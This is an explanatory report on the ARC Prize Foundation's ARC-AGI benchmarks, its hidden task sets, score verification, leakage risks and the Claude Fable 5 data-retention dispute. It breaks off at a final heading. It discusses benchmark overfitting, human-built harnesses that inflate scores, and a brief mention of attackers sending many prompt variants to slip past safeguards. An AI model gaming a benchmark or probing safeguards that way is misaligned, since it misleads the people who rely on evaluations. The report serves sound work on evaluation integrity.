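# How the ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models and verifies claimed scores

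## The foundation, its benchmarks and its three sets of tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI systems handle problems they have not seen before. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded it in April 2024, and Greg Kamradt is its president. The first of its three benchmarks is a collection of puzzles that Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, in March 2026. The foundation also runs a yearly prize competition and a leaderboard of commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that four labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) included ARC-AGI scores in the documents accompanying their new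 models in 2025.

Donations from individuals, foundations and AI labs fund the work. *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's official testing policy, gives sponsors no privileged access to hidden tasks and no say over what the foundation tests or when it publishes.

### Puzzles and games

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is a puzzle on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few solved examples, usually two to five, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid. In an easy puzzle, the example inputs might show coloured blocks at different heights, and the outputs might show the same blocks resting on the bottom edge. The rule is that blocks fall, so the test-taker moves the blocks in the new grid to the bottom edge.

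Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one rule of that kind, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical report on the second benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning is defined within the puzzle. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

People can solve the puzzles in both benchmarks without language or schooling, using only concepts that small children grasp, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. The test-taker gets two attempts at each output grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while the average participant in the ARC-AGI-2 trials solved 66% of the puzzles they tried.

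ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzle with a game that comes without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven possible actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player knows which actions are available, but not what they do or what counts as winning. In a sample game from ARC Prize's developer documentation, coloured blocks lie scattered on the grid, clicking a block removes it, and the level ends when none remain. The first level has one block, the second four and the fifth 64. The game is trivial once you know the rules, but a newcomer has to discover both that clicking removes blocks and that the goal is to remove them all. The benchmark's real games combine several such mechanics and get harder from level to level.

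Finishing is only part of the score. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the games, the mark for a completed level depends on how many actions the model spent compared with a person:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

Suppose a typical person clears the four-block level in six clicks, two of them just to find out what clicking does. A model that also needs six clicks scores 100% for the level, and one that needs twelve scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The foundation squares the ratio of human to model actions to penalize trial and error. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a model at five times the human count to save money, so the lowest score for a level that a model finishes is 4%.

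Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game of five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth and the last for five fifteenths. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that completes the first four levels but not the fifth gets at most two thirds. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The human baseline in the ratio comes from tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, and each had one try. The foundation first used the second-best player as the baseline, then switched in April 2026 to the median of those who finished the level. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could otherwise set the baseline for everyone. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level no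 longer rules out full marks. The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text around it gives 115%. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. On the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A score of 100% is therefore well above what one ordinary person would get across the whole set.

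### Why the tasks stay hidden

The policy rests on the principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explained that this has to cover the builder of a system as well as the system, because a builder who knows the problems risks encoding their own intelligence into the solution. For example, a programmer who has seen the falling-blocks puzzle can write a few lines of code that move every block to the bottom edge. The program will then solve the puzzle, but the programmer will have done the inferring that the test is supposed to measure.

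This problem is called overfitting, which means doing well on particular tasks, or tasks much like them, without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. To show how far overfitting can go, the foundation released software that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying moves recorded from human players.

That software is an extreme case of a harness, the software around a model that passes it the task, manages its memory and returns its actions. A harness can contain a lot of human insight. The foundation hired researchers to build some harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from this work. On another, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation takes this as clear evidence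 that help designed around known games does not carry over to unknown ones. But neither game is among the three it lists as the builders' practice material, so the results better support the narrower claim that the same harness can greatly raise a model's score in one game and leave it unchanged in another.

Hiding the tasks stops a system from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. A company can have a model repeatedly invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until it has covered most of the kinds of puzzle that the hidden set could contain. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether on purpose or not. Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its written reasoning,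 the model still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the benchmark's own colour code. This shows that ARC material was well represented in the training data, though the foundation says it cannot measure how much that material helped the model's score.

The foundation responded by deliberately making the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, with little overlap in how they work. For ARC-AGI-2, it had aimed to make the sets similar enough that a score on one would predict a score on another.

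### Public, Semi-Private and Private

The foundation divides each benchmark into tasks that anyone can have and two hidden sets, which it guards to different degrees.

| | Public set | Semi-Private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the tasks | Anyone | The foundation, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | The foundation and a very small number of trusted partners |
| What they are for | Practice, training and demonstration | Official scores of commercial models; for ARC-AGI-2, also the running standings of the competition | Final scores of the prize competition |
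| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training and 400 evaluation puzzles | 100 puzzles | 100 puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 1,000 training and 120 evaluation puzzles | 120 puzzles | 120 puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games (the "public demo") | 55 games | 55 games |

Chollet and colleagues count 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, all taken from ARC-AGI-1, but *Navigating ARC-AGI*, an independent guide, gives about 1,000. The larger number fits better with the foundation's remark, in its report on the games, that ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one.

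The foundation has given contradictory accounts of whether ARC-AGI-3's public games are easier or harder than the hidden ones. In its technical report of April 2026, it describes the public games as easier for both people and machines. In its testing policy, as it stood in November 2026, it describes the public demo as harder than the Semi-Private set and expects models to score higher on the hidden games. Outsiders have little evidence to resolve this because the foundation publishes game-by-game results only for the public demo and gives only totals for the hidden sets, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes. A model's public-demo score alone therefore doesn't show whether its hidden score will be lower or higher. Among the older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 has public puzzles that are easier than its hidden ones, while the foundation sorted ARC-AGI-2's puzzles so that average human accuracy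 differed by only about one percentage point between sets.

Until 2024 the only hidden set was the 100 Private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The competition ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and entries had no internet access and limited computing power. These limits kept the puzzles safe but excluded the models people were most curious about. Companies such as OpenAI do not hand over their leading models to run on someone else's machine. Testers can reach these closed models only through an API, an interface that sends each task to the company's servers and returns the model's answer, so testing one means showing the tasks to the company.

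The foundation responded in mid-2024 with a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which allowed internet access and carried no prizes. It ranked systems by their scores on the public evaluation puzzles and used 100 new hidden puzzles, the Semi-Private set, as a check. Most early entries scored lower on the hidden puzzles. Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 competition, scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 9% to 5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 from 21% to 14%. Only the engineer Ryan Greenblatt's entry, which had GPT-4o write and refine small programs, scored about the same on both, at 42% and 43%. The foundation could not say how much of the gap came from overfitting, how much from models having seen the public answers in training, and how much from the public puzzles being easier.

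By December 2024 the foundation was quoting Semi-Private scores as the main result. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that it used separate puzzles to keep the competition's Private set from leaking. The name "Semi-Private" reflects the risk that the new set might leak too, since the foundation still sends the tasks to companies, even though they agree not to store them.

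### What the Private set is for

Scores can reveal a little about a test set even if the puzzles never leave the competition. Every ARC-AGI-1 contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 Private puzzles, and entrants received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team that changed its program and saw its score rise learned something about puzzles it could not see.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation therefore shows entrants only their Semi-Private scores during the contest and uses the Private set to decide the final ranking. Under the 2026 ARC Prize rules, participants must publish their code before they receive an official Private score. Entries still run without internet access, which rules out any system that calls GPT or Claude through an API.

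The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Four teams passed 85%, the foundation's target for the competition. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and no team claimed the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score.

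These programs ran offline on puzzles that no company's servers had received, so a leak through an API cannot explain Chen's 91.25%. Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of it, because entrants can train on the public puzzles and ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles resemble those by design. The result is therefore firm evidence of skill at this kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence of skill at anything new.

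OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Semi-Private ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the Standard harness, the plainer of the foundation's two setups. Tufa Labs' ARC-AGI-3 result does not show that its system is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, because the two played different games and the rules on preparation differed. Tufa Labs entered an agent in a contest devoted to ARC-AGI-3, where entrants are meant to prepare for the games. For its official leaderboard, the foundation wants general-purpose models that, as far as it can tell, nobody has specially prepared.

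## Choosing which systems to test and checking claims from outside

The foundation chooses which models to test at its own discretion. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, it picks "public models from trusted sources" and can change its criteria at any time. Systems already on the Verified Leaderboard, the list of scores the foundation measured itself, may not meet the current criteria. The foundation does not test every model because it has little money and few staff, and because every test shows the hidden tasks to another company.

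The main numerical criterion is that a company selling access to its models through an API must take in more than $10 million a month. The foundation says this is to "ensure sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting". In other words, a company with that many paying customers has to keep its model good at coding, writing and whatever else they pay for, so it can't specialize the model for puzzles, whereas a startup without customers could do so and use the score to raise money.

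The argument holds for a model that is good only at puzzles, but it is weaker for a large company that adds practice puzzles to a huge training run, because customers may not notice any loss in the model's other abilities. Chollet and colleagues suspect that leading models have been trained on such puzzles.

The foundation publishes no revenue figures, so outsiders cannot check how strictly it applies the revenue rule. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists models from young companies such as Inception and Reflection next to those of OpenAI and Google. When the maker of an open model runs no API, the foundation tests the model through another provider, but the policy does not make clear whose revenue counts in that case.

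On the same page, half of the 38 entries from June to November 2026 have a dash in place of an ARC-AGI-3 score, with no reason given. A dash does not mean that the model failed.

### The $10,000 cap

The policy caps the cost of a single run on the Semi-Private set at $10,000. The figure dates from the 2024 leaderboard, and the foundation has often reported results above it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gives a cost of $40,000 for Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry. In December 2024 Chollet announced two scores for OpenAI's o3 model, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He identified one as within the limit, and the other, higher score came from a setup with 172 times the computing power.

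ARC-AGI-3 made the cap harder to keep, because a game can take hundreds of moves and the model has to respond to each new situation. In June 2026, testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 Semi-Private games cost more than $10,000. The foundation acknowledged this in a social media thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and announced a hard maximum for each game. An even split of $10,000 across the 55 games would be about $182 a game.

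Cost also affected whether older scores stayed comparable. In the same thread, the foundation announced that it had reworded its instructions to models. Under the old wording, GPT and Gemini models had returned only their moves, with no written reasoning, so they carried no notes into the next turn. The foundation did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Their scores therefore come from a slightly different test.

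Three months later the foundation published twelve results for GPT-6 Astra, covering two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. All twelve runs exceeded the cap, and together they cost roughly $359,000. The cheapest cost $17,332 and the most expensive $49,791, or about $905 a game. The most expensive run had reasoning switched off, perhaps because a model needs more turns when it plays without reasoning.

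ARC Prize's post on these runs does not explain why they exceeded the cap, and the policy has no exception that covers them. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still state that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The cap applies to the cost of a run, whoever pays, so these runs exceeded it even if the foundation did not pay the full amount. It may not have, because the published costs are retail prices and it accepts API credits from labs.

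If a model doesn't finish the test, the foundation marks the remaining tasks as wrong, which affects comparisons between models. A model that has to stop at $182 a game gets no credit for what it would have won later, while a model with a limit of $905 can keep playing. An ARC-AGI-3 score from a run that cost about $10,000 may therefore understate what the model could do with the larger budget.

### One run per score

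The foundation runs each test once and does not average over several runs. A model can answer the same puzzle differently on another day, and any particular 120 puzzles may happen to suit it. Suppose a model would solve 90% of all puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 kind. The standard error of its score on 120 of them, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 120) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

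About 95% of such scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a reported 90% has a margin of about 5 points either way. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 92.5%, a gap of about one puzzle. Some of the luck cancels when two models are tested on the same puzzles, but a one-puzzle gap is still too small to rank them. Averaging several runs would reduce the effect of a model's variability, but not the luck in which puzzles the set contains, and it would multiply the cost.

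### Scores that the foundation has not checked

Anyone whose system doesn't qualify for the Verified Leaderboard can submit it to the Community Leaderboard through GitHub, a website for sharing code. In its submission instructions, ARC Prize requires public code, at least one new idea and a method that could plausibly work on unseen tasks. It reviews entries lightly and does not normally run them.

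As of June 2026, the instructions called self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design" and said the website would not display them, but the leaderboard does. Three systems from July 2026 have scores of 99% or more on the ARC-AGI-3 public demo. None of the ARC-AGI-3 entries has a score on hidden games.

One of the foundation's own entries, the Human Intelligence Harness, shows that a high score on the public demo can come from people working out the games and writing what they learned into the harness. Its description reads "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness," and it scored 95.3%. The foundation also entered a version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, with memory and the ability to run code. It scored 5.2%. The leaderboard doesn't name the models behind the two entries, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

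A reader who sees an ARC-AGI score in an announcement therefore needs to know which tasks it covers, who ran the test and what software was used with the model. For example, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is a post by Strands Agents, the team behind an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. It contrasts the team's result using Anthropic's Opus 5 with the model's official score of 30.16%.

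The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public demo, but doesn't name the set. The team ran the test itself, with a harness that saved every board to a text file and let Opus 5 search that file, write and run Python scripts, and queue moves. The foundation gives models no such tools in its official tests. The 99.95% is therefore a self-reported score on public games for a model with tools.

The score may well be accurate, and others can try to reproduce it because the code is public. But the jump from 30.16% to 99.95% doesn't measure how much the harness adds, because the games changed along with the software. The team describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use every day, but the code in the post also uses tools from PRO-LONG, an existing harness for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's results page also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, but the foundation measured that score itself.

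### How an outside system gets a verified score

ARC Prize said that organisations' reasons for announcing ARC-AGI results include product launches and startup fundraising. It set up its verification programme because self-reported scores were not comparable, and it counts only scores on a hidden set as verified.

The process starts with the Community Leaderboard, from which the foundation's board chooses a few exceptional entries. The board consults outside academics when it wants a second opinion. The whole solution must be open source, so publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is not enough. The public must be able to buy access to any API the solution calls. The foundation rarely accepts a system that would send the hidden tasks to a provider it doesn't trust.

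The entrant then packages the system as a Kaggle notebook, a program that runs on the contest site's machines. The notebook must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. It may use computing power rented elsewhere, but everything must set up and start automatically. The foundation reads the code to make sure it doesn't log sensitive information or contact unknown services. It then replaces the public tasks with the Semi-Private ones and runs the notebook with the foundation's own account keys.

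Poetiq, a startup that builds software around other companies' models, went through this process in late 2025. Its system prompts a model to write a program that solves the puzzle, then runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. On 20 November Poetiq announced its first results, including a score above 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) pointed out that this score was for the public puzzles. Poetiq expected its ARC-AGI-1 results to drop on hidden puzzles, but thought its ARC-AGI-2 score might hold up better because that benchmark's sets were more closely matched.

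By 9 December the foundation had verified a score of 54% at $30.57 a puzzle for Poetiq's system, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). This was lower than the first claim but still beat the previous record of 45% at $77.16 a puzzle, set by Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model inside the verified system, scored 31% on its own at $0.81 a puzzle, so Poetiq's software added 23 points at about 38 times the price.

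The different puzzle sets may not be the only reason the score dropped from above 60% to 54%. Poetiq's announcement covered systems that used both Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so the two scores may come from different versions. When Poetiq announced $45.8 million in funding, it cited the Semi-Private result. In late December it claimed 75% on the public puzzles with a newer OpenAI model, but in early February 2026 the verified table still listed it at 54%.

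An independent researcher then took the record. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers from several models and has GPT-5.2 read all the reasoning before choosing two. Land measured 76.1% on the public puzzles and submitted the system on 15 December 2025. Seven weeks later the foundation announced a verified score of 72.9%.

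The foundation could not test exactly the system that Land had built. It used OpenAI's API under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store prompts and answers. This disabled the tools the model used to run and correct its own programs. Land also reports that the API was unstable during the test. The verified run cost $38.99 a puzzle, about twice as much as Land's own run.

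That comes to about $4,700 for 120 puzzles, and Poetiq's comes to about $3,700. The foundation reimburses up to $2,500 for each new verified high score. When ARC Prize introduced this arrangement in 2024, it said entrants would pay the rest themselves, which would encourage them to write economical code.

### The agreement rule

The foundation accepts an outside score only if the Public and Semi-Private results are in "good agreement". They may differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the two sets are closer in difficulty on some versions than on others. A Public score far above the Semi-Private score can be a sign of overfitting.

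The table applies the current limits to older results. The foundation may not have had these limits when it tested them.

| System | Benchmark | Public | Semi-Private | Gap in points | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 42% | 43% | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Icecuber, tested 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 17% | 22 | 10 | No |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% | 4 | 10 | Yes |
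| Poetiq, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Above 60% | 54% | More than 6 | 3 | No |
| Land, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% | 3.2 | 3 | No |

On ARC-AGI-1, Greenblatt's system passes the rule, while icecuber fails because its public score was more than twice its hidden one. The rule is lenient toward weak systems, though, because it is based on the number of points lost rather than the proportion. GPT-4o lost nearly half its score on the hidden puzzles and still passes.

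On ARC-AGI-2 both Poetiq and Land miss the 3-point limit, yet the foundation verified both scores. The fault may lie in the limit, because chance alone can easily produce a gap of more than 3 points. The foundation publishes no error rate for its rule, but a rough calculation, which is not the foundation's, gives an idea of it. Take an honest system that solves half of all ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, public or hidden, and treat the 120 puzzles in each set as independent draws of equal difficulty. Each score then has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the difference between the two scores has one of

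√(4.6² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The 3-point limit is less than half of that. The two scores land within 3 points of each other only about 36% of the time, so the rule would reject nearly two thirds of such systems. Half of the rejected ones would have done better on the hidden puzzles. The scores of a system with a true rate of 90% vary less, but it would still pass only about 56% of the time.

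To accept 95% of honest claims, the limit would need to be about 13 points for a system that scores 50% and about 8 points for one that scores 90%. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Land's more than half the time, and a gap of at least 6 points, roughly the size of Poetiq's, about a third of the time.

These figures probably overstate the role of chance. Scores vary less because the foundation balanced the ARC-AGI-2 sets for difficulty, and because some puzzles have several test grids and give partial credit. But the typical gap would have to shrink by about three quarters for 95% of honest systems at the 50% level to pass a 3-point limit.

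The rule also can't detect overfitting that comes from practising on thousands of similar puzzles, because the practice will raise scores on both sets and they will still agree. *ARC-AGI-3* includes a rule meant to keep specially prepared systems off the official leaderboard, but the testing policy sets an agreement limit for outside ARC-AGI-3 entries, which could include harnesses built for those games. The two documents leave open whether such a harness could join the Verified Leaderboard by passing the agreement check.

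### Badges and penalties

The maker of a verified system may display an ARC Prize Verified badge, but only next to the verified score. For example, Poetiq could put the badge next to its verified score of 54%, but not next to the 75% it later claimed.

The foundation investigates if it suspects that someone has targeted the hidden tasks or manipulated a result. It can remove the score from the Verified Leaderboard, announce that the score is invalid, and bar those responsible from future tests, permanently if necessary.

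The policy lists no specific penalty for announcing an unverified score without the badge. ARC Prize asks people who do so to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize has not verified the result. The Strands Agents post describes the method at length but does not name the data set or mention that the score is unverified.

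## How hidden tasks are protected when a model runs on company servers

To test a closed model, the foundation has to send its hidden tasks to a company that would benefit from knowing them. In its testing policy, ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". It tries to limit leakage through agreements with the companies, its own test settings and new benchmarks.

### How a task could leak

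The prompt for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle contains the solved examples and the new input grid, but not the answer. Leaving out the answer offers little protection because people can work it out. An ARC-AGI-3 run reveals more, since the model receives the board again after every move. A full record of a run shows how the game responds to hundreds of actions, which someone could use to rebuild parts of the game.

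Once a prompt reaches the company's servers, the company might log it. Staff could then read it, or it could end up in the training data for the next model, perhaps by accident. A model with a search tool could also leak a puzzle by typing a description of it into a search engine.

| How a task could leak | Defence | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores the prompt | Zero data retention agreement | No. Providers publish general terms, but not their agreements with the foundation |
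| Staff read the stored prompt, or the provider trains on it | Confidentiality agreement, and any promise by the provider not to train on customers' data | No |
| A search tool passes part of the task to the web | The foundation leaves web search off | Mostly. The foundation publishes its settings for each model |
| Small leaks add up over many tests | Few tests, and a new benchmark about once a year | Partly. Results and release dates are public, but unpublished runs are not |

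The foundation requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. Under the terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) after it has returned the answer. But it may keep data where the law requires it, and it may keep a session for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. A coloured grid seems unlikely to trigger those systems.

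A tester can lose the protection of zero retention by using certain features. Anthropic keeps data for 29 days when a customer sends prompts in batches, and for up to 30 days when the model runs code on Anthropic's servers. It does not block these features for customers who have a zero-retention agreement. The agreement also does not bind outside websites, so the foundation needs a separate rule against web search.

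The foundation's Provider Adapter harness for ARC-AGI-3 can work under zero retention, even though it preserves a model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. When Anthropic's servers condense a conversation, they return the result to the customer, who sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic stores nothing in between.

Confidentiality agreements are harder to judge because the foundation signs them "where applicable" and does not list the companies that have signed. It also relies on personal relationships with researchers and leaders at the labs, which may help but can't be assessed by outsiders.

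The foundation wants to limit exposure, but ARC Prize's results page lists 38 entries from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026, and one entry can cover several runs. The foundation ran the hidden games twelve times for GPT-6 Astra alone. A repeat run with the same company probably adds less risk than a first run with a new one, but it is still another chance for a storage mistake.

New benchmarks limit the damage from old leaks if they arrive in time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the hidden games was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. The newest benchmark had stopped distinguishing the best models from one another in about half a year, and ARC Prize was still exploring what the next one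 should measure when it posted about that result.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a safety measure at Anthropic conflicted with the foundation's retention rule. On 9 June, the company began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days. The class included Claude Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic offered to the public. The measure also applied to customers with zero-retention agreements and to those who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

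The foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. It said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts, but Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that test models, published scores for Fable 5.

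Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that retaining prompts helps detect attacks that become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each can look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many requests. A system that deletes each prompt immediately can't compare it with later ones.

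By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in controlled cases, such as when the automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company has also promised not to train models on the data.

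These assurances did not satisfy everyone. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter in lebovic's discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* objected to a promise of deletion "in almost all cases", reading it as permission for Anthropic to keep data for as long as it liked.

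Unlike a bank, the foundation was testing the same company that stored its data. It has to take a provider's word with or without the new policy. With zero retention, it trusts Anthropic not to store the tasks, and with 30-day retention, it would have to trust Anthropic not to misuse them. But even if Anthropic keeps its word, someone could steal a stored copy or put it in the wrong dataset by mistake, and the foundation cannot make a leaked task secret again.

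Anthropic did not exempt the foundation from monitoring, though a known nonprofit that sends grid puzzles is an unlikely attacker. The argument against exemptions is that attackers steal accounts, and an exempt account would be a good one to steal. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports misuse through stolen customer credentials, which it finds hard to detect without monitoring.

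Anthropic changed course at the start of September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Automated systems still look for misuse across many sessions, but they send their warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review the data. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which has a similar purpose, in August.

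The foundation's results page now gives these scores for the three Fable models:

| Model | Date on the page | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | None |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 97.5% | 90.0% | None |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

Neither the foundation nor Anthropic has publicly explained the arrangement that made these tests possible, and the page does not show when the tests took place. Fable 5's entry gives the model's launch date, but the foundation declined to test the model at launch.

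The most likely explanation is that Anthropic granted the foundation zero retention. Anthropic's terms in November 2026 still required 30-day retention for all three models "unless expressly authorized by Anthropic", so the company could make exceptions. The foundation's policy requires zero retention from every provider. For Fable 5.2, the foundation may instead have used the new system, which was due to become available that autumn. It could also have relaxed its own zero-retention rule.

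The missing ARC-AGI-3 scores don't settle the question, because Claude Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either, and the retention requirement does not apply to it. In July, The Decoder reported, citing ARC Prize, that "Fable-class" models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but it did not say which task set was used. That figure may come from the public demo, which the foundation can run without exposing hidden tasks.

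### Looking for a leak in the scores

Since the foundation cannot inspect a company's servers, it also looks for signs of leakage by tracking the gap between Public and Semi-Private scores over time. Companies can train on the public tasks, which should raise their Public scores. If the hidden Semi-Private tasks leak, scores on them should rise too, so a narrowing gap can be a sign of a leak.

But the gap between public and hidden scores can also narrow without a leak. Scores can't exceed 100%, so two scores near the top must be close together. Ten of the 38 recent entries scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their public scores can be at most 1.5 points higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so its public score can be at most 0.1 points higher. The gap can also narrow when better models have already solved the easy public tasks and are starting to solve the harder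 hidden ones.

Whether scores suggest a leak can depend on how one measures the gap between public and hidden results. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 public demo and about 1.5% on the hidden games. In July, as Zeng and colleagues report, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% and 7.78%. The gap grew from about 3.4 to 5.6 percentage points, which would suggest no leak. But the ratio of the public score to the hidden score fell from more than 3 to about 1.7, which would look like a warning. The foundation's policy does not specify which measure it uses.

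On ARC-AGI-2, a fairly large leak can go unnoticed because scores vary by chance. Suppose 12 of the 120 hidden puzzles leak to a company whose model would otherwise solve half of all puzzles. The model now solves all 12 instead of about six, so its expected score rises from 50% to 55%. That 5-point rise is smaller than the typical difference of 6.5 points between two honest scores, according to the rough calculation used earlier for the agreement rule.

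The signal also requires the foundation to know which set is harder, and it has changed its position on this for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still called the public demo easier in its June thread on Opus 4.8, and used this to explain the model's lower score on the hidden tasks, but it calls the demo harder in its November policy.

The foundation has given no reason for the reversal. Its change to the human baseline cannot be the reason, because that happened in April, before the June statement. The foundation may have revised its view after seeing newer models do better on the hidden games, or one of the statements may be a mistake. The scores from June and July fit the earlier description.

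Whether a leak narrows or widens the gap between public and hidden scores depends on which games are easier. If the public demo is easier, a leak raises the hidden score toward the public one. If the public demo is harder, a model already scores higher on the hidden games without a leak, and a leak would raise that score further above the public one.

ARC-AGI-2's Private set would allow a cleaner comparison, at least for open-weight models, which the foundation could run on it offline. A much higher score on the Semi-Private puzzles than on the Private ones would be suspicious, although small differences could still be due to chance. Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% in the offline contest, so the leading models' scores of 93% to 96% on the Semi-Private puzzles are not suspicious in themselves.

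### Practice on similar tasks

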